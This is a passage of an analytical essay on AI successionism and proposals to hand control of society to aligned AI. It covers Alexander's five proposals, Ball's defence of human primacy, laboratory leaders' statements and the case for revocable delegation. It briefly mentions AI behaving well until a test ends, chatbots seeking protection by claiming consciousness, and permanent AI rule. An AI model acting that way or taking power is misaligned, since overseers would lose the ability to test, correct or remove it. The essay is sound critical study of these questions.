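The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, even if they now favour continuing it. Our descendants might then face a tragic choice between what they owe to one another and what is impartially best. If he is right, a defence of humanity based only on how much good it does may eventually support its extinction.

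### What extinction would take away

Torres sorts views about human extinction by separating the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. Nearly everyone agrees that the process would be bad if it caused suffering or cut lives short. They disagree about whether the state matters as well:

- On an *equivalence view*, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process is bad. If everyone freely chose not to have children, and nobody suffered as a result, there would be nothing bad about humanity's disappearance.
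- On a *further-loss view*, being extinct is also bad because of what would no longer exist, such as future happiness, art or unfinished science.
- On a *pro-extinctionist view*, being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though most people who hold this view oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

The table applies these positions to a peaceful extinction. Some authors wrote about slightly different cases, so the entries are inferred from their arguments.

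| Author | Nobody follows us | Good, conscious AIs follow us | Closest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torres | Not bad | Not bad | Equivalence, with some qualifications |
| Shiller | Not bad in itself | Better than humans continuing | Pro-extinctionist about *Homo sapiens* if good successors are available |
| Faggella | Terrible if no other conscious beings exist | Good if they carry consciousness further | Further-loss about consciousness, but willing to lose *Homo sapiens* |
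| Lavazza and Vilaça | Tragic | Still tragic, but less is lost | Further-loss |
| Erler | A loss | A much smaller loss, especially if we survive as the AIs | Further-loss |
| Scheffler | Bad, because much of what we value disappears | Depends on which of our projects they continue | Further-loss |
| Frick | Bad, because humanity has final value | Probably still bad | Further-loss |
| Williams | Humans may object | Humans may still object | None, since he defends loyalty instead of ranking outcomes |
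| Alexander | Perhaps a total loss | Acceptable if they meet his conditions | Further-loss |

A further-loss view supports the presence claim only if successors couldn't make up for the loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying, because only the death of everyone would end the future. But AIs could supply the happy lives that estimates like Bostrom's count, so some of the people most worried about extinction have the least reason to insist that the future contain humans. Frick's view supports the presence claim much better, because he values humanity itself.

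If "humanity" includes worthy AI descendants, Shiller isn't proposing human extinction, but people can still disagree with him about whether *Homo sapiens* should have descendants of its own kind.

### Why people might want to believe it

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, tries to explain why successionism spreads and sets aside whether it is true. He thinks it spreads because it relieves the unease people feel about building AI.

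Many AI developers know the argument that their work could end in disaster, but also think of themselves as good people. It is sad to imagine becoming obsolete and frightening to imagine everyone dying. People also don't want to be on the losing side of history, and after centuries of useful inventions, they expect good things from technology. Successionism removes the conflict between these thoughts by treating AIs as our worthy heirs, so that their builders are heroes and our replacement is progress.

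Kulveit thinks such an ideology can arise without anyone deliberately inventing it, as people combine familiar ideas, such as that humans are cruel, that we should care about more kinds of beings, that AIs are our children or that progress is inevitable. The combinations that relieve the most discomfort are more likely to spread. AI systems could also help spread them, since a chatbot that claims to be conscious may win attention and protection from its users.

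This explanation is plausible, but Kulveit supports it mostly with quotations from successionists, which show what they believe and not why. He expects the unease to be strongest among people closest to the development of AGI. If successionism were more common among them, that would fit his account, but the cause could also be that people who already like the idea of machine successors choose to work on AI. Moravec was looking forward to such successors in 1988, long before most AI researchers had to worry that their work might kill everyone. Evidence that people became more sympathetic to successionism after they started building advanced AI, and less sympathetic after they left, would support his account better.

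A similar explanation would fit the belief that humans are essential. The thought that nothing could replace us is comforting, especially to someone who fears losing her job to a machine. The belief also gives people who work to prevent AI disasters a heroic role. A commenter on Kulveit's essay says someone could write much the same essay about AI safety, and Kulveit replies that he has notes for one about belief in AI doom. Shiller uses this kind of explanation against his opponents when he says that creatures attached to their existence will be reluctant to accept his conclusion.

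None of these explanations refutes the belief it explains. Shiller's premises would be just as plausible if he had found them comforting, and Frick's argument would be just as strong if he was afraid of extinction. Kulveit recognises this and gives separate arguments against successionism. One is that humans could still become much wiser, so we shouldn't make an irreversible decision now. Another is that we don't yet understand consciousness or value well enough to know what we would be destroying.

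These explanations can still affect how much we trust popular opinion. If people would believe something whether or not it was true, the number who believe it is weak evidence for it. This is a reason to give less weight to applause at a symposium and to the common feeling that humans must be irreplaceable. The argument is much weaker against people who simply want humanity to continue. They are expressing a wish, not claiming a fact about the universe, so explaining where the wish came from doesn't show that they are mistaken.

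## Whether humans should keep the final say

The authority claim is that humans are entitled to decide the future even if something else would decide better. Someone can want humanity to continue without caring whether humans govern, but this claim gives them a reason to care. Between October and December 2026, people in and around the AI industry argued publicly about the claim in a dispute over "handover", which means deliberately giving aligned AI control of society's direction for the sake of human interests.

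Scott Alexander defends handover in *Against Against Handover*, an October essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He complains that some critics confuse supporters of handover with successionists, who would let AIs take over at humans' expense. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. Both groups might put the same AI in power, but only supporters of handover would regret it if the AI harmed people.

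### Five ways to hand over control

Alexander describes five proposals, from weakest to strongest, and admits that they are science fiction. The weakest, which he calls "Kemalist AI", is to build AI soldiers that are loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person. He argues that a president who wants to be a tyrant fails today because workers and soldiers believe in democracy and would rise up. Once machines do both jobs, whoever commands the military AIs could seize power. If several officials had to approve every order, they could agree to rule together. A system in which 51% of voters approved each order with private digital keys might work, but he doubts anyone would build it.

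The name seems to refer to the Turkish army, which long saw itself as the guardian of the republic Kemal Atatürk founded, but also removed elected governments it disapproved of. AI soldiers would likewise have to judge for themselves what counted as a betrayal of democracy.

Alexander says the defenders of freedom have to win every time because a dictator has to win only once. If the chance of a successful coup were 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one within a thousand years would be 63%. But the same arithmetic applies to AI soldiers if their loyalty has any chance of failing each year.

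In the next proposal, "President Claude", a constitutional amendment allows an AI to run for president. Alexander imagines a candidate that can't lie, wants only to serve the public, asks for advice where it is weak, and agrees with you more than any human candidate does. Voters could replace it at the next election. But he wants an AI president partly because corrupt humans might win elections with AI-made propaganda. If voters can't keep out a bad human, they might not be able to remove a bad AI either.

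In Alexander's "Parliament of Angels", each citizen trains an AI on her political views, perhaps by answering a questionnaire or naming a commentator she mostly agrees with. The AI then votes as she would if she were better informed and had thousands of hours to negotiate, but she can override it and vote directly. Alexander wants to avoid the tricks that interest groups play on voters in California's referendums. He gives the invented example of an End Homelessness Act that gives one cent to the homeless and, in a clause near the end, $10 billion to the group that wrote it.

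Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'*, lists "Night Watchman" as the fourth proposal. In political philosophy, a night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud, and leaves everything else to them. An AI in that role would presumably have the final say on security but leave most other decisions to humans.

The strongest proposal is "God". If people built a godlike AI and satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned, Alexander would rather let it choose a direction for itself and for humanity. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo quotes the instruction he would give it: "please arrange the world as you see fit".

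The table shows what humans could still veto or reverse. Several entries are inferences from how each arrangement would work.

| Proposal | What AI controls | What humans could veto | How humans could take control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemalist AI | Armed force | Laws and policies, through ordinary politics | By a vote, if the AI soldiers accept it as democratic |
| President Claude | The presidency | The president's decisions, through Congress and the courts | By electing someone else or repealing the amendment |
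| Parliament of Angels | Most law-making | Any vote that a citizen's own AI would cast for her | By a majority voting directly to end the system |
| Night Watchman | Security, presumably | Most other matters | Perhaps only with the AI's agreement |
| God | Everything | Nothing, unless the AI allows it | Only if the AI gives it back |

The proposals that give more work to AIs don't always take more power from people. A citizen who could override her AI on any issue would have more direct power over it than she now has over her representative in Congress, even though AIs would write almost all the laws.

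### Is government a service?

Alexander bases his case on what he calls the liberal outlook, in which the state exists to help individuals achieve their goals by providing services such as coordination, public order and redistribution. People don't usually object to replacing a service provider with a better one. If robots collected rubbish more safely and cleanly than humans, towns would use robots, and Alexander sees no reason to treat legislators or presidents differently.

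He thinks resistance to this idea comes from a nationalist outlook, in which the state expresses the life of a people and one of their own should lead it. He argues that white Americans who voted for Barack Obama can't have wanted the candidate who looked most like them. They were probably looking for competence, ethics and good judgement, and an AI might have more of all three.

The comparison with other services overlooks a government's control of the police and the army, which lets it decide whether anyone may replace it. A town can dismiss its rubbish collectors, but a provider that its customers can never dismiss is their ruler. Alexander's premise therefore supports an AI president with a fixed term much better than it supports a god.

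Citizens also want incompatible things from government, whereas almost everyone wants their rubbish collected. Jack Despain Zhou argues in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) that every group, and even every person, is a coalition of competing wills. If so, humanity has no single will that an AI could carry out, and a permanent peace would have permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. This explains why people need to be able to reopen a decision after losing. It doesn't show that an AI would govern worse, because human governments create losers too.

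Alexander's choice between a nationalist and a liberal outlook also omits a third view, in which people value helping to make the rules they live under. Someone with this view needn't care about a president's race. Obama was a citizen who had to obey the same laws as everyone else and leave office after eight years. An AI president might have the same term limit, but it wouldn't have to live as a human under the laws it signed.

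### Ball's defence of human primacy

Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, rejects handover. He gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October and adapted it for OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, which opens with a note that the views are his own.

Ball asks his audience to imagine a company whose AI systems do almost everything better than human competitors who also use AI. Its owners would have a strong reason to stop intervening. If companies everywhere did the same, people would give up their primacy over commerce, and the market might serve machines as much as people. Ball doesn't claim to know what would follow. Machines that cared about humans might make everyone rich, a few people might hold all the power, or everyone might lose power.

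Like Kulveit and colleagues, Ball describes a loss of control that could happen without anyone choosing it. Alexander wants people to choose handover deliberately, so an objection to drifting into it doesn't automatically apply to his position.

According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people in the industry expect AI to sideline humans because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He told the audience that he despised the consensus and rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy". He argued against inevitability by saying that someone who held this view five or ten years ago, if told what AI can do today, would probably have predicted much higher unemployment than there is.

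That is evidence that displacement is slower than people expected, but it is weak evidence about where displacement will end. If a few remaining bottlenecks are protecting jobs, employment could stay high until machines overcome them. Ball accepts that he might be wrong. He said that if autonomous companies started to outcompete human ones, many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

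According to The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine, Ball's positive argument was that humans are justified in keeping control because they built society and civilisation. He said AIs may join the conversation but must recognise that it is a "human conversation". He calls his attitude "human chauvinism".

If building civilisation earns control of it, AIs could earn a share by building the next part. People alive today also inherited most of civilisation rather than building it themselves. The argument works better if Ball means that humans already have institutions for deciding things together, and that newcomers should join on terms the existing members accept. Countries treat immigrants roughly this way, but they also let many of them become citizens and vote, so this version supports initial human control more than permanent control.

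The Salient agrees with Ball that humans should keep their primacy but thinks he gives no good reason why they should. It says he treats human activity as valuable merely because it is human, and offers little to hope for beyond using AI to ask bolder questions and become "a man expanded". It argues that more knowledge wouldn't make anyone care about human freedom. The magazine wants AI to help people become freer and more virtuous, and suspects that Ball can't argue for this because OpenAI would then have to judge how its customers use its products.

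The criticism is partly fair, because anyone who argues against replacing humans should name something worth keeping. But the authority claim doesn't require humans to be virtuous, just as citizens don't have to pass a character test to vote. Basing human authority on virtue would even put it at risk, because a kinder and wiser AI would then have the better claim.

The two student publications differ about how far Ball would go to protect human primacy. The Salient says he would restrict information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalise the industry, and it fears this would create a monopoly. The Crimson presents his remark about liberalism only as a warning about what might become necessary. A few humans could still rule everyone else under human primacy, so primacy alone wouldn't protect most people's say in the future.

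### Consent and the missing alternative

Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks when she published her essay on 11 November. Someone building AI at a large laboratory told her that rule by a superintelligence, ideally a benevolent one, wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option and thought it much better than everyone dying. His attitude closely fits Ball's description, but Parekh reports that other people Teslo met welcome the idea. According to Parekh, Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories, and a larger share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of it. Her estimate is rough because it comes from conversations.

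Teslo asks what role the consent of most of humanity would play, and what democracy would mean in a society whose direction people no longer decided. A worldwide referendum could answer the objection about consent but not the one about self-determination, because people who voted for an AI ruler couldn't reverse that choice later. She also asks how people would remain useful to one another. That would be a problem if machines did all the work, even if people kept the vote.

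She calls *AI 2040*, a proposal by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete account of handover. Programmable Mutter's *Machine god metaphors eat your brain* summarizes it quite differently, as a plan in which countries delay AI development and restrain it by threatening to destroy each other's computers, and people end up with gods as servants. Whether this counts as handover depends on whether the servants would stop when people told them to.

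In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that almost nobody wants handover but argues that its critics have nothing better to offer. As far as he can tell, every alternative that involves building superintelligence is either worse or too unstable to last. The only plan he knows of that is less doomed than handover is not to build superintelligence. He says the companies have no plan and hope that they and wiser AIs will work something out.

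Mowshowitz discusses a proposal by Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked on safety at OpenAI. Barak wants people to stay in control by using AI to monitor AI, while aligned systems stay far enough ahead of misaligned ones to contain them. Mowshowitz objects that this would require a limit on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know how to set or enforce one.

An agreement not to build superintelligence would also need enforcement. If countries could agree to that, they might also be able to agree on a speed limit, so Mowshowitz needs a reason to think stopping would be more stable. One possible reason is that inspectors could check a ban on very large training runs more easily than whether humans were still making a company's decisions. Another is that once superintelligence existed, the temptation to give it more control would never go away.

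His argument is about what is feasible, so it doesn't show that handover would be legitimate. If the only choices are handover and not building superintelligence, someone who believes humans have a right to decide has a strong reason not to build it. She would have to accept handover only if stopping development were also impossible.

### What people at the laboratories say

On 25 November Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people at Anthropic thought superintelligent AI should make some of humanity's decisions, and that executives at rival companies were increasingly objecting. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* attributes the view to some employees associated with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. They reportedly think that humans will and should hand over authority safely instead of fighting to keep it. A company spokesperson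 disputed this and said that Amodei has always supported human supervision.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports his denial alongside two earlier remarks. In late 2024 he forecast that AIs would become leaders and give humans orders. In February 2026 he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety are at stake.

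Neither remark clearly contradicts the denial. A safety-critical case might be a car braking for a pedestrian, which is a task rather than a way of governing. The remark about leaders was a forecast, and people can forecast things they don't want. Still, the forecast makes it reasonable to ask what Amodei would do to prevent that outcome.

A slide used inside Anthropic several years ago is weaker evidence. Axios reported that it described the company's vision as "utopia ruled by god in a box". The newsletter Obsolete attributes the slide to Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, and quotes the phrase as a bracketed remark in a question about the company's vision for the next 5, 10 or 15 years. Mowshowitz says that the slide came from a 2023 presentation, probably without full corporate approval, and that Amodei wasn't the speaker. The phrase could have been a joke, and it describes the god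 as both ruling and confined.

Other people at the companies have also said where they stand:

- Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that people should not be "okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".
- Sam Altman of OpenAI said that curing cancer at the price of losing all agency and control would be "a terrible sales pitch". This criticises the pitch and doesn't say whether he expects the loss.
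- Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, rejects the silent consensus, according to Mowshowitz.
- Tom Brown, another Anthropic co-founder, expects a "handoff", according to Parekh, who is relying on other people's quotations from a 2025 interview.
- An OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" says that opposing handoff in principle is easy, but that organisations succeed by giving more of themselves to AI.

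All of these people have commercial interests. Anthropic first sold shares to the public a week before Amodei's denial, and OpenAI and Meta compete with it. Mowshowitz thinks the "top AI executives" in the Axios report are mostly people at OpenAI. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* quotes Amodei accusing rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they praise human agency while selling much the same automation. The companies' products are better evidence of what they are doing than their slogans, but don't show what anyone ultimately hopes for.

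Amodei accepts that AI may take over tasks such as driving or designing drugs from beginning to end, but he thinks governing should remain with legitimate democratic processes. But some tasks affect who governs. Whoever does the engineering to build the next generation of AI also influences the values of every system that follows. Amodei says it wouldn't be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models fully autonomously and that people may want to limit such self-improvement, though he doesn't say where the limits should be. According to Anthropic's filing for its share sale, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September.

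Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has warned about this kind of handoff inside companies. According to Mowshowitz, it wants governments to require reports on how much of the development process companies have automated. Such reports could show whether companies were handing over decisions before anyone outside had a say, though they wouldn't settle who should decide.

Obsolete argues that a democratic process would have to start by asking whether to build labour-replacing AI at all. Anthropic once gathered about 1,000 Americans to help revise the principles it gives Claude, but the company chose what to ask and what to do with the answers. Amodei has said he would accept joint oversight by a group of democracies, which he expects to take years to arrange. He also thinks that extremely powerful AI could arrive within about a year, so the decision might be made before the institutions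 that are supposed to make it are in place.

### Supposing an AI governed better

People defend human authority on three grounds, and often mix them. They may think that humans get better results, that humans have a right to govern themselves, or that giving up control is too dangerous because nobody could undo a mistake. To separate these grounds, suppose everyone knew that a particular AI would govern better than humans for as long as it ruled.

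The argument from results would then support the AI, even if people grow wiser by governing themselves. That growth is also a result, so an AI that really governed better overall would already have taken it into account, perhaps by leaving many decisions to people.

Humans would still have a right to self-government even if AI governed better. A colony may demand independence even if its foreign rulers build better roads and run fairer courts, and an adult may refuse an operation that her doctor rightly believes would help her. Amodei relies on this right when he compares the case for handing control to AI with old arguments for autocracy and says that efficiency wouldn't justify giving up self-determination.

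The right to self-government has limits, however. A patient who refuses an operation mostly risks her own health, while a government can start a war that kills people in other countries. If human rule were certain to end in nuclear war and an AI could prevent it, many people who believe in self-government would let the AI intervene. The right therefore justifies accepting somewhat worse government, but probably not a catastrophe.

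The argument from self-government also covers only a people's own affairs. If digital minds turned out to be moral patients, humans who made every decision for them would be ruling others as well as governing themselves. Humans could still claim the final say over human life, but they would need another argument to exclude digital minds from decisions about digital life.

If people knew that an AI would govern well for as long as it ruled, caution would no longer be a reason to refuse its rule. Ten years of good government would not give them that knowledge, so they would still have a reason to avoid an arrangement they couldn't undo.

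### How anyone could know

Alexander's strongest proposal applies only if people have determined "to our own satisfaction" that the AI is fully aligned, and they could be wrong about that. Ball's comments suggest that experts may not even be satisfied. According to Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026), Ball wrote in September that human experts already can't, or soon won't be able to, give robust guarantees that the most advanced AIs won't do dangerous and unpredictable things. He added that predicting something more intelligent than yourself is hard almost by definition.

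An obvious test would be to let an AI run a town, then a state, and compare the results with those of human governments. This could provide good evidence about the AI's competence, but weaker evidence about what it would do with permanent power. People could stop the trial, so it wouldn't fully reproduce a situation in which the AI's power was permanent, and Hendrycks warns that a clever AI could behave well until a test was over.

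People might ask other AIs to examine the candidate, though Amodei warns against relying too heavily on AI-generated safety research, because the systems that produce it may not be trustworthy. Researchers might instead learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. That would help them detect pretence, but they would still have to predict how those goals would develop over centuries.

They would also have to agree on what "better" meant, which is hard when goals such as freedom and safety have no common scale. An AI could outperform every human government on crime rates and life expectancy and still make choices that half the population hated.

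Caution is the ground that gains most from this uncertainty. Suppose good AI government is worth 1, human government is worth 0.6 and bad AI government is worth nothing. If people are 90% sure that an AI is good, permanent handover today has an expected value of 0.9, which is better than keeping human government forever. But suppose they could spend a century finding out for certain, and then hand over only if the AI was good. The expected value would be

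(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.96

A century of worse government hardly affects the total if the arrangement that follows lasts for a million years. So waiting is better than handing over control now, unless the chance that humans destroy everything in the meantime is more than about 6%. If the century of study would expose only half of the bad AIs, the limit falls to about 3%. If people are already 99% sure that the AI is good and the study would be conclusive, the limit is about 0.6%.

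Alexander might think the risk of waiting is higher than any of these limits. He writes that if politics keeps degenerating at its recent speed for another fifty years, it will probably end in dictatorship, civil war or some form of annihilation. But people can recover from many dictatorships and civil wars, so only part of that risk is irreversible. Waiting is the more cautious choice if human mistakes are usually reversible and an AI government wouldn't be. If an irreversible human mistake were likely soon and people had good evidence that the AI was safe, it would be more cautious to hand over control.

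### Delegating for good

A right to decide normally includes a right to let someone else decide. People elect representatives, give relatives power of attorney and follow their doctors' advice without reading the research. Forbidding humanity to ever delegate a decision to AI, even when almost everyone wanted to, would also restrict self-government. The authority claim is therefore compatible with an AI president or a parliament of AI delegates, provided people agree to the arrangement and can end it.

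Permanent delegation is harder to justify, although people make some irreversible choices. Someone can donate a kidney, and a country can join a union that has no procedure for leaving. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that freedom doesn't include the freedom to sell yourself into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that was supposed to justify it. Permanent delegation would likewise end collective freedom, even if the new ruler were kind.

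A vote for permanent handover would also bind people who voted against it. Zhou writes "I do not consent", and a majority for handover wouldn't change that. Democracies often impose decisions on people who disagree, but the chance of winning a later vote gives the losers a reason to accept the result. A permanent handover might remove that chance.

If eight billion people chose to hand the final say to AI, and that choice governed the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate for the Earth, fewer than one in a million of those affected would have taken part. Unborn people haven't consented to human government either, but they could change it once they were born, whereas they could change an AI government only if their ancestors had kept it revocable. The same reasoning counts against a permanent ban on handover, which would also take a decision away from later generations.

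Obsolete similarly distinguishes individuals who choose to hand particular decisions to machines from "a tiny group of technologists making that choice for everyone". It objects both to how few people would be choosing and to the choice being permanent. A fair worldwide vote would resolve only the first objection.

In Alexander's weakest proposal, AI soldiers are supposed to stop a tyrant from taking power, and making the handover revocable could defeat that purpose. If a simple majority could switch the soldiers off, a tyrant could disable them by deceiving a majority. If nobody could switch them off, people would have permanently given up control of armed force, even though everything else about their government stayed the same. A compromise might be to require a two-thirds vote at three elections over ten years. A tyrant would find it hard to deceive the public for that long, but a public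 that really wanted the change could still make it.

A legal right to take back control would also be of little use to people who had forgotten how to govern. Officials who only review an AI's proposals may slowly lose the skill to write their own, and nobody has a reason to notice while the AI performs well. A country that wanted to remain able to take back control would have to let people go on running some things themselves, even where the AI did them better. Those things would be run less well as a result, and a rival that didn't make the same choice might gain an advantage. Mowshowitz expects this sort of instability.
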